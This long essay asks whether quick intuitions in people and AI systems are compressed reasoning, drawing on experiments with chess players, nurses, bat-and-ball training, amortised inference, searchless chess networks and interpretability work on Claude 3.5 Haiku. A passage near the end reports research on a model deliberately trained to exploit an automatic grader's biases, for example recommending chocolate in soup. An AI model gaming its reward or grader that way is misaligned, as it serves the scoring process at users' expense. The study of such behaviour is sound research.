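If wishful thinking makes pyrite look like gold to the novice as often as real gold does, his impression has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that he is looking at gold. Likewise, Jill's impression that Jack is angry is no evidence of his anger if his face would have looked angry to her whatever his mood. The compression view can therefore clearly explain how a bad history can make an impression worthless, but this does not refute Huemer. Under his principle, how Jack looks gives Jill some justification for believing that he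 is angry, and Moretti doubts that anyone who accepts the principle must add this to the justification she already has.

An impression can also have an irrational history and still be informative. Moretti imagines a benevolent demon who ensures that when the novice's wishes make a pebble look like gold, it usually is gold. Many people would still find something wrong with the novice's belief, but anyone who knew about the demon should treat the novice's impression as evidence that the pebble is gold.

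The third row matters most for the compression view. An intuition that comes entirely from past reasoning can still add to a present argument if it draws on cases the argument omits, just as the nurse's alarm adds to the chart when she notices signs that are not on it. Suppose a head teacher proposes a rule requiring pupils to report friends who cheat, arguing that cheating is unfair to honest pupils. A teacher with thirty years' experience finds the rule wrong but can't say why. Her reaction may come entirely from many old cases she once thought through, in which pupils reported one another out of spite. The head's argument omits those cases, so her reaction should make him less confident. If he himself feels that the rule is right after a week spent drafting the argument, that feeling should not make him more confident. The same caution applies when several judges, whether people or AI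 models, agree after learning from the same material.

### When an argument and an intuition conflict

The pebble example also covers cases where intuition and argument disagree. Suppose a pebble passes the checklist but does not look like gold to the prospector. In the first row of the table this leaves 48 gold pebbles and 24 pyrite ones, and in the third row 40 and 20, so in both rows the chance that the pebble is gold falls from 80% to 67%. In the second row it leaves 32 and 8, so the chance stays at 80%, because her disagreement is just a slip. In all three rows the pebble is still more likely to be gold than pyrite, so the argument outweighs the intuition, but a better judge or a weaker checklist could reverse this.

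Philosophers and head teachers rarely have such numbers. A compression theorist would ask what produced the intuition and whether the argument already accounts for that source. If the intuition comes from experience of similar cases and the argument ignores that experience, the theorist can reasonably suspect a false premise before finding one. If it comes from a wish, or from cases unlike the present one, the argument should prevail. The theorist would also try to turn the intuition back into reasons, as the interviewers did with the nurses, because stated reasons are easier to check.

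On the independent-source view, an intuition that an argument's conclusion is false is already a reason to reject that conclusion, even if the person hasn't found out where the intuition came from. If the argument is valid, the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false, but validity doesn't determine whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. The premises usually rest on how things seem too. If it seems much clearer that the conclusion is false than that every premise is true, the person may conclude that at least one premise is false without knowing which.

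The two views often lead to the same conclusion. On both, people should give up the naive comprehension axiom, even if it still seems true. A compression theorist can say that people learned about collections from ordinary examples, which do not include the set that causes the contradiction. A defender of the independent-source view can say that each step of Russell's short proof seems at least as clear as the axiom.

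The compression view and the independent-source view differ when someone can't find the source of an intuition. Suppose the teacher thinks about the rule for a month, still finds it wrong, and can't connect her reaction with anything in her past. On the compression view, she may rely on her record with similar rules, if she has one, but she should give her reaction little weight without any sign that it comes from good learning. On Huemer's version of the independent-source view, failing to find a source is not a reason for doubt, so she may go on believing that the rule is wrong unless the head's argument is strong enough to outweigh her intuition.

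## What experiments show about the origin of quick judgements

The teacher who can't connect her reaction with anything in her past might learn more from an experiment than from introspection. She may once have reasoned through such cases and no longer need to. She may have learned to recognise them from examples, without reasoning, as a child learns to tell dogs from cats. Or she may have no skill with such cases and be answering an easier question instead. Kahneman and Klein mention people who guess a student's final grades from the fact that she read fluently at four. Most of them immediately think of grades about as impressive as the early reading, although early reading is a poor guide to final grades.

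As Peirce argued, people can't reliably tell where a judgement came from by how it feels. But if quick judgements are compressed reasoning, people's behaviour should show it. They should be able to reach an answer slowly before they can reach it quickly, and explaining the reasoning to them should change their quick answers as well as their considered ones. Their quick answers should also go wrong where the original reasoning would have gone wrong.

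### Chess positions and burning buildings

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. According to *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), he found that masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, whereas novices considered more moves with less direction. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chessboard for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the position from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others.

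Chase and Simon concluded that masters see a position as a few familiar groups, or chunks. A master sees a castled king, its rook and three pawns as one item, while a beginner sees five separate pieces. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns. Fernand Gobet and Simon later found that strong players have a small advantage even on random boards, which can contain a few familiar groups by chance. They proposed that masters also combine chunks into larger templates for whole positions.

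These experiments test memory, so they don't show how well masters play when they have no time to calculate. In 2004 Bruce Burns compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, which allow less than 5% of the usual time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings. So the best players at slow chess are mostly also the best at fast chess, but the figure could be just as high if everyone played much worse at speed. Gobet and Simon came closer to measuring that loss in 1996, when they estimated that Garry Kasparov played only about 100 rating points below his tournament strength in simultaneous matches against teams of masters. But Frenk van Harreveld and colleagues found in 2007 that ratings predict results less well as the time available shrinks, among strong players as well as weak ones. Masters keep much of their strength when they play fast, but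 calculation still adds to it.

The chess results fit Simon's account of intuition as recognition. They don't show how players learned the patterns, since a player may have analysed a position carefully or simply seen it often.

Gary Klein and colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews in the 1980s. Most commanders considered only one option under pressure, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out in that building. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and if he couldn't fix it, he moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. Only the first idea is intuitive in the sense used here, because the commander then checks it consciously. The commanders had learned by imagining and discussing fires as well as by fighting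 them, so their experience probably included a good deal of explicit reasoning.

Larrick and Feiler describe a medical study that is more informative about what experts have compressed. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from accurate lists of the visible features, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first, but dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, even when they saw the photograph afterwards. The experts seem to have learned which features to look for and which to ignore, and the list interfered with that. If they had been running quickly through a checklist, an accurate list should not have made their diagnoses worse.

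### What people can report about their own judgements

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that we often can't find out whether people reasoned by asking them. In one study they described, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, no shopper mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had mattered. In other experiments, participants gave much the same explanations as outsiders who guessed what would influence people. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements using a theory about what is likely to cause such judgements.

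Critics have narrowed this conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that many of the experiments asked participants about an effect visible only to someone comparing two groups. A participant who saw one version of a story can't observe what she would have said about the other. Anders Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much better while solving a problem than when explaining their answer afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks later suggested that the shoppers may have been nearly right about their reasons. Someone who inspects the stockings from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse, will end up with the rightmost pair. She is still judging by quality, and position affects only the order in which she compares the pairs.

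So people who say "I just saw it" may still have reasoned, and people who offer an argument may not have used it. Moral dumbfounding raised the same problem. Klein's colleagues got around it by asking the neonatal nurses about particular infants instead of how they judged in general. Kahneman and Klein add that some of the cues the nurses described had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings. The original nurses can't have got the unpublished cues by speeding up a textbook procedure. They may have reasoned privately about earlier infants, but learning from cases is the simpler explanation.

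Researchers can also infer a rule from a judge's verdicts. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the eleven scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced the verdicts. Applied to new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose verdicts they were based on, because the clinicians were inconsistent. A simple weighing of cues may thus capture most of what is good in a judgement, even if the judge never consciously weighed anything. The results don't establish that the clinicians were unconsciously calculating a weighted sum, since a different process might give similar verdicts.

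### Answering the same question twice

Someone who answers correctly after thinking may have corrected a wrong first impression or may have had the right answer from the start. The two-response method distinguishes these possibilities. Participants first give whatever answer comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. To prevent deliberation during the first answer, researchers usually set a tight deadline and make participants remember a pattern of dots while they respond.

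In *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) used this method in four experiments with 419 people. In one kind of problem, a group contains 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and a person drawn from it is funny. Being funny suggests a clown, but accountants outnumber clowns by 199 to 1, so "clown" is the better answer only if clowns are more than 199 times as likely as accountants to be funny. The other problems were syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict. For example, "Roses are flowers" is believable but doesn't follow from "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water". Participants had a three-second deadline, the memory task, both, or only an instruction to be quick. Three seconds is roughly how long other people needed just to read a problem and click on an answer.

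| First answer | Final answer | Problems like the accountants | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

Of the correct final answers, 74.8% on the accountant problems and 87.6% on the syllogisms followed a correct first answer. Neither the deadline nor the memory task lowered the number of answers that were correct both times. When people's first answer was wrong, their final answer was usually wrong too.

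Each problem had only two possible answers, so people could have got some right by guessing. On control syllogisms, where belief and logic agreed, about 23% of first answers were wrong. If guessing caused all of those errors, people guessed about 45% of the time, and would have guessed correctly on about 23% of the syllogisms where belief and logic conflicted. Their first answers to those were right about 46% of the time, so guessing can explain at most half of the correct ones.

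Researchers have since found much the same pattern in other tasks. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* reports it for the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells the name of a different colour. Beucler and De Neys (2026) asked people for a word that connects three others, such as "bank" for "river", "note" and "account". Hendrick, in *Rethinking Fast and Slow*, writes that when people's final answer was correct, their first answer, given under a deadline of six to eight seconds, had also been correct about 70% of the time. People whose knowledge of words was more closely interconnected gave more correct first answers.

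The word puzzles are among the best evidence that people can give quick answers they never reasoned out. Hardly anyone has ever worked out step by step that "bank" goes with "river", "note" and "account". People know each pair of words from ordinary speech, and the three cues together bring the answer to mind. They can easily check the answer afterwards, but they don't find it by checking.

Other tasks do require thought. Charbit, Boissin and De Neys (2024) gave 100 people puzzles about completing a grid of abstract shapes, with ten seconds for the first answer. They classed 12% of participants as solving the puzzles intuitively, 38% as needing to deliberate and 50% as inaccurate. The grids are new to everyone, so people can rely little on memory. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* reports that thinking improved on people's gut estimates of quantities in 62.9% of cases.

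A comparison of age groups gives some support to the compression view. Petrova (2026), in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, describes a French study in which more than 300 pupils attempted problems like the accountant one. The 17-year-olds gave more correct first answers than the 12-year-olds, and only the older group improved when given time to think. Among the older pupils, those with higher cognitive ability were the most likely to correct a wrong first answer. But they were not much more likely to get the first answer right, whereas adults with higher ability are. People therefore seem to learn to solve such problems by thinking them through before they can solve them quickly, as we would expect if practice compresses reasoning. But the study compared different pupils at one time, so it can't show that any individual went through those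 stages.

These results also matter for Greene's argument about the trolley cases, which links deontological verdicts with quick processes and consequentialist verdicts with slow ones. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, a review that covers moral judgement as well as logic, concludes that there is no solid basis for the claim that only slow thinking can reach certain answers. In 2019 Bago and De Neys reported two-response experiments on moral dilemmas. Most of the people whose final answer was to sacrifice one person to save several had given the same answer at first.

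### Whether quick logical answers come from logic

A quick answer can be correct even if it didn't come from quick reasoning. In the accountant problem, anyone who picks the larger group will be right, even without weighing the description against the numbers. Syllogisms may allow similar shortcuts.

Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, tested this with arguments in which a conclusion can match the wording of the premises without following from them. One premise was always a conditional, such as "If the tumour disappears, then the cancer is cured." Adding the premise "The tumour disappears" makes it valid to conclude that the cancer is cured. If the added premise is instead "The cancer is cured", the wording matches just as well, but it doesn't follow that the tumour disappeared, because something else might have cured the cancer. In a third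 kind of argument, the conclusion contradicts part of the conditional, so the wording doesn't match.

Earlier researchers had found that people rate the conclusions of valid arguments as more believable even when they aren't asked about logic, and took this as a sign of logical intuition. Ghasemi and colleagues asked students to judge sometimes whether a conclusion followed and sometimes only whether it was believable, and found that matching explains most of the effect. In their second experiment, with 130 students, validity raised acceptance by an estimated 72 percentage points when students judged believability. Matching alone raised it by 55 points in arguments that were all invalid.

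The students were then trained in logic and scored 90% on average in a test of the material. After the training, the effect of matching on the invalid arguments fell from 93 points to 21 when they judged logic, but did not reliably fall when they judged believability. If the original effect had come from a quick sense of validity, a better grasp of validity should have changed it.

This is a good reason to doubt that every apparently logical intuition is compressed logic. It is weaker evidence against the claim that reasoning can become quick with practice, because the believability question never asked students to use what they had learned. Matching also doesn't explain the remaining difference of 17 points. Other experiments have not settled the matter. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* argues that people's apparent sensitivity to logic comes from shortcuts, but *Exploring Logical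 Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* reports evidence that people quickly take account of numbers like those in the accountant problem.

### Turning an explanation into a quick answer

A more direct test of the compression view is to teach people some reasoning and see whether their first answers change. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, used a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at leading universities such as MIT and Princeton get this wrong, and up to 90% at less selective ones.

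Participants solved puzzles of this form before and after an intervention. They answered each puzzle twice, the first time within eight seconds and while remembering a dot pattern. During the intervention, one group read short explanations of why the tempting answer is wrong and the other answer is right, while a control group solved the same examples without explanations.

In the second study, correct first answers rose by 45.7 percentage points, from 8.3%, among people who read three explanations, and by 6.1 points, from 5.2%, in the control group. In the first study, which used two explanations, they rose by 30.0 points in the trained group and 11.9 in the control group. Among people who began to answer correctly only after the training, about three-quarters of correct final answers followed a correct first answer. In the first study, these people often made mistakes at the start of the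 new set of puzzles but answered correctly by the end, so they seem to have needed a few attempts before the solution came quickly.

The participants might have learned only a trick, such as halving whatever answer comes to mind. To check, the researchers added puzzles with two balls. In one, a bat and two balls cost $2.60 in total, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. The tempting answer for the price of one ball is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30 cents, but the correct answer is 15 cents. Correct first answers to these puzzles rose by 22.7 points after training, compared with 6.4 points in the control group. So some participants had learned more than the trick, though the rise was smaller than on the original puzzles, which suggests that others understood the puzzles less flexibly.

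Thirty-four of the trained participants returned two months later. This time, 40.0% of their first answers were correct, down from 57.8% just after the training but still far above their level before it. The training did not improve their answers to other trick questions that require a different method.

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing System 1*, found the same result with problems about stereotypes and probability, and *Adieu Bias* reports it for 147 French speakers on three kinds of task. *Boosting debiasing* reports that almost all participants benefited when sessions were repeated. People don't always need an outside explanation. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) repeatedly gave people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem without comment. Few worked out the solution, but those who did gave correct first answers to the puzzles that followed.

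These training studies are the strongest experimental support for the compression view's causal claim. Within minutes of consciously following an argument, people can use it with little time or attention. Their quick answers also extend only to the problems the explanations cover, as one would expect if the answers came from those explanations. But eight seconds is long enough for a practised person to do a little arithmetic, even while remembering a dot pattern. Some of the first answers may therefore be fast reasoning of the sort Descartes described, with few enough steps to hold in mind at once. The wrong answer of 10 cents may also be brief reasoning, since many people can say that they got it by subtracting $1 from $1.10.

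### Amortised inference

Computer scientists have an exact way to describe how a slow calculation can give way to a fast habit. Suppose a clinician wants to know how likely a patient is to be ill. Let *h* be the patient's condition and *x* the evidence, such as a test result. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability p(h | x), but using it means doing the calculation afresh for every patient. In amortised inference, the clinician instead learns a function q_φ(h | x) that goes directly from the evidence to an answer. The symbol φ stands for the function's adjustable settings, which are the same for all patients. Learning consists in finding the settings that minimise

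L(φ) = E_x [ Σ_h p(h | x) log ( p(h | x) / q_φ(h | x) ) ]

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fast answer is from the exact one. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. E_x averages it over the evidence seen in training, so common cases count more than rare ones. A learner with limited capacity will therefore do best on the cases it meets most often.

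The exact probability inside the logarithm doesn't depend on φ, so minimising L(φ) is the same as minimising

−E_(h,x) [ log q_φ(h | x) ]

The average is over pairs of evidence and actual condition, so a learner can estimate it from a record of test results and which patients turned out to be ill, without calculating p(h | x).

Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have a disease and 9% of people who don't. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease depends on how common the disease is.

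| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Ill patients who test positive | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients who test positive | 81 | about 89 |
| Chance that a patient who tests positive is ill | 53% | 9% |

A clinician who works where 10% of patients are ill will see 90 ill patients among every 171 who test positive. If *q* is the probability of illness she has stored for a positive test, learning means minimising −[90 log q + 81 log(1 − q)]. This is smallest when 90/q = 81/(1 − q), so q = 90/171, or about 53%. After enough patients, a positive result simply makes her think, correctly, that the chances of illness are about even.

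She then moves to a screening clinic where only 1% of patients are ill. The test is the same, and out of habit she still assumes that a patient who tests positive has a 53% chance of being ill. Of every 98 patients who test positive, she will expect about 52 to be ill, but only 9 are. *Can we train better medical intuition?* (Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin, 2026) warns that clinicians' intuitive impressions can override statistical reasoning, with severe consequences, and explores whether training like that used for the bat-and-ball problem could help.

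The example suggests a test of whether someone is reasoning unconsciously or using a stored answer. If the clinician were quickly applying Bayes' rule, telling her the new disease rate should change her answer at once, whereas a stored answer will change only as she sees new cases. A learned response that takes the disease rate into account could also adjust immediately, but she would probably need experience of several clinics to acquire it.

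No such test can show how she acquired the habit. One clinician may have applied Bayes' rule to hundreds of patients until she knew the answer without calculating. Another may have guessed, found out which patients were ill, and adjusted her guesses. (A chess program can also learn either from its own slow search or from the results of games.) Both clinicians would say 53% and would be wrong after the move. Their quick judgements are equally reliable, but only the first clinician has compressed her own reasoning.

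Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman proposed in 2014 that people use amortised inference. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues later argued that this could explain why people give too little weight to the base rate in some experiments and too much in others, depending on what was informative in the cases they learned from. The proposal explains the pattern well, but so far it is mainly a description of people's answers, with less detail about how the brain produces them.

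### Regular environments and adequate feedback

The clinician's habit was good while she stayed in the first hospital because positive tests predicted illness at a steady rate and she found out which patients were ill. Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires two such conditions. The environment must contain cues that are regularly connected with what the person is judging, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

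People can develop skilled intuitions from regularities that don't always hold. Poker players can do so because good bets pay off more often over time, even though any one bet may lose. By contrast, long-range political forecasting seems to offer little to learn. In Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study, highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them then fell ill, and each apparent success made him more confident.

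When James Shanteau reviewed research on professions in 1992, he found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and mathematicians, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts and bad at spotting fraud. People rarely notice where their skill ends, so their confidence is a poor guide to how skilled they are at a particular task.

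Philosophers appeared on neither list. Judgements about who knows what may well meet the condition of regularity, since whether someone knows something depends on features such as what they saw and whom they asked. It is less clear that these judgements get the right feedback. People often find out whether an informant was right, which teaches them whom to rely on. But Smith was right about the ten coins, so someone who thought he knew would never discover the mistake from events. They could discover it only from how other people use the word "know". This is the right kind of feedback if knowledge is whatever competent speakers pick out with the word, but if competent speakers could all be wrong about what knowledge is, it trains them only to agree with one another.

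Moral judgement, like auditing, seems to be a mixed case. People get quick feedback on whether a remark has hurt someone, but not on whether the hurt was deserved. They also learn what others approve of, but approval can be a bad guide, as the example of slavery showed. In the footbridge case, even someone who pushed the man would never find out whether pushing him was wrong.

Training in philosophy doesn't obviously make people's quick judgements about cases more reliable. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which they presented trolley cases affected professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, even among specialists in ethics. Philosophers do get feedback on whether an argument is valid or a definition has a counterexample, so they may be skilled at analysing cases without having more reliable first reactions to them.

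Defenders of the independent-source view can reply that Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to skills learned from experience. If people see that modus ponens is valid by understanding it, they don't need a record of past successes. This reply is plausible for simple logic and perhaps for Ross's principle about promises, but less so for verdicts that change with the order of the questions. A lack of feedback doesn't show that such verdicts are wrong or unreliable, but nobody has yet found a way to measure how reliable they are.

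## What lies behind an AI answer given without reasoning

A language model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas can reply with just "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it may only have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to go with "Austin". People's quick judgements raise the same question of whether reasoning lies behind them, but the evidence about machines is better. Engineers sometimes know that a model's quick answer is compressed reasoning because they compressed the reasoning themselves, and researchers can look inside a network and change what happens there.

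### Answering in one pass

A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. These numbers go through a fixed series of layers, each of which adjusts them, partly by using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

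A model that answers in a single token has to reach the answer in one pass through its layers. Writing out reasoning first gives it hundreds or thousands of passes, and each can use what the earlier ones wrote. Suppose the question is whether 7 appears an odd or even number of times in 3 7 1 7 7 2. A model that writes out its reasoning can go through the digits and write "odd", "even", "odd" at each successive 7. Each step needs only the last word written and the next digit. A model that answers directly has to process the whole string in one pass, with the same number of layers however long the string is.

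*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on twelve kinds of task, including this counting problem. When models answered it directly, their accuracy was close to chance. The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict the final answer from a model's internal state while it was still writing its reasoning. On the counting problem, the add-on's accuracy stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. The model therefore used the written steps to work out the answer, rather than to explain one it already had. On easier questions, the early internal states often contained rough information about the answer. The researchers used such signals to let one model skip its written reasoning in up to 16.2% of cases with very little loss of accuracy.

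### Search trained into a fast network

Game programs offer the clearest cases of built-in compression. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Their method, expert iteration, repeats four steps:

1. A fast network, the apprentice, plays games against itself to produce positions.
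2. A slow search program, the expert, studies each position by simulating thousands of continuations, spending more of them on moves that have done well so far.
3. The apprentice learns to predict the expert's results from the position alone.
4. The expert uses the improved apprentice to decide which moves to explore, which makes its next searches stronger.

In step 3, the apprentice learns how the expert divided its simulations among the moves. If *n*(*s*, *a*) of the *n*(*s*) simulations from position *s* began with move *a*, and the apprentice gives that move probability π(*a* | *s*), training minimises

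−Σ_a [ n(s, a) / n(s) ] log π(a | s)

Suppose the expert runs 10,000 simulations and gives 6,000 to one move, 3,000 to another and 1,000 to a third. The expression is smallest when the apprentice gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. This is amortised inference, except that the target probabilities come from a search instead of Bayes' rule.

Anthony and colleagues first tested the learning step by training a network to imitate a search that had no network to guide it. After learning from about 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, although it used one pass per move and the search used 10,000 simulations. When a network of this kind guided the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the original search's simulations produced a win rate of only 56%.

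AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned in a similar way. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes how tree search improved on the network's choices, and the network then learned to predict the search's moves and the results of the games. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in all three games.

The network and the search support each other, but the support is not circular, because the original Hex search needed no trained network. It played games out with random moves and counted the wins. The rules of the game and the results of finished games thus provide a starting point that does not depend on the judgement of either the network or the search. Mill thought reasoning needed such a starting point, though he looked for it in what people know directly.

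### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a neural network could learn to predict the results of a chess engine's search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, spending 0.05 seconds on each move. Producing the 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing on a single machine.

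The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. Their largest version had 270 million adjustable settings. It predicts the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest value, without examining the opponent's replies. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it wasn't simply remembering them.

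In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that a program would play on, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. They also ran a tournament among programs. For AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, the table gives the better of the two networks they tested without search.

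| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 2024 transformer | 2299 | Not applicable |
| Stockfish 16, as used to produce the training data | Not applicable | 2711 |

A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. Search therefore still made a large difference, and the transformer fell well short of the engine it had learned from. (The comparison is rough, because the other programs could see the whole game and the transformer saw little more than the current position.)

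Some of the transformer's failures came from information missing from its training data. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate would take. The network therefore had no basis for ranking a win in three moves above a win in five. In completely winning positions it sometimes switched between plans and risked a draw, so the researchers had Stockfish choose the move in those positions. The network had learned which moves were winning but not how to finish the game, much as a stored aversion to pushing can leave out why pushing is usually bad.

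The network's skill also depended on the kind of position it had learned from. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that its play falls close to amateur level in Chess960, a version of the game that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. An engine that searches can still work out the consequences of moves from an unfamiliar starting position. The network, like the clinician who took her old sense of a positive test to a screening clinic, is applying judgement it learned under different conditions.

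Later programs have improved on the 2024 network, though it remains strong. *CHSM8* (2026) presents chess models that take instructions about playing style. Three of them scored only 6% to 17% against DeepMind's searchless networks. In the same tests, another recent model, ChessLFM, gained about 310 rating points by searching, but took about 30 times as long over each move. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network with 191 million parameters that learned from Leela. Versions of Leela that combined this kind of network with search outperformed Stockfish and other programs in several elite computer tournaments. The strongest programs still search, and they use fast networks to improve the search.

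### Training written reasoning into direct answers

Developers can do something similar with a language model. They have it reason in writing about many questions, delete the reasoning, and train it to go straight from each question to its answer. Where they can check the answers, as in arithmetic, they can discard the wrong ones before training. Otherwise the model will learn its own mistakes, just as a learner who misremembers one of Descartes's relations learns the wrong answer, forty-eight, by rehearsal.

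We can't expect this to work for every kind of reasoning. Xu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a transformer can't carry out some long chains of steps in a single pass. A model trained on direct answers to the counting problem might learn to handle short strings but still have to guess at long ones. It would have compressed the results of the reasoning on familiar cases without learning a method that works on every case.

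Another approach keeps the steps but takes them out of the text. After each pass, the model feeds back its internal state instead of a word, and it repeats this a set number of times before answering, so the user sees no reasoning. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that work this way. For logic puzzles whose steps were known in advance, the researchers measured which intermediate conclusions the model favoured at each hidden step. It favoured conclusions from early in the argument first, then later ones, and finally the answer. When the researchers made the model turn one of its early hidden states into a word, it took much longer to reach the right answer. A word commits the model to one possibility, whereas a hidden state may be able to keep several open.

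After the model had ranked the correct answer first, further hidden steps sometimes replaced it with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small program to estimate when to stop, which raised one model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 71.7% to 78.9%. So even an answer that comes from hidden reasoning may be worse than one the model reached a few steps earlier.

### Hidden steps and shortcuts

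Most language models have had no such training, so researchers have to look for hidden steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of it out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or rhyming words. They traced how the features affected one another in the copy, then tested their conclusions by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original.

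The researchers found two steps within one pass for the Dallas question. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the sentence, it would have had no Texas step to replace. But the researchers also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model used an inference and a shortcut at the same time, and both favoured "Austin".

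Another of their experiments distinguishes a trained habit from a more general strategy. It used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in an automatic grader. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", because training had rewarded it for exploiting the grader's bias towards chocolate in recipes. The answer came mostly through direct connections from recipes to chocolate, with weaker support from features that represented the grader's biases. The same model also ended a list of law schools by advising the user to call the emergency services if they witnessed a crime. The grader supposedly favoured this advice too, but nobody had trained the model to give it. The advice depended heavily on the features that represented the grader's biases. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the share of replies with this advice fell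 from 42% to 6%.

Models can also prepare for words they have not yet written. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" before starting the next line, and these affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Such planning is compatible with the short horizon that Xu and colleagues report, since planning a rhyme one line ahead is much easier than foreseeing the result of a long count.

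Chess networks provide another test, because a move that looks like instant recognition may depend on looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without its search program, using puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. A simple probe of the network's internal state could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Interfering with information about that future move had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

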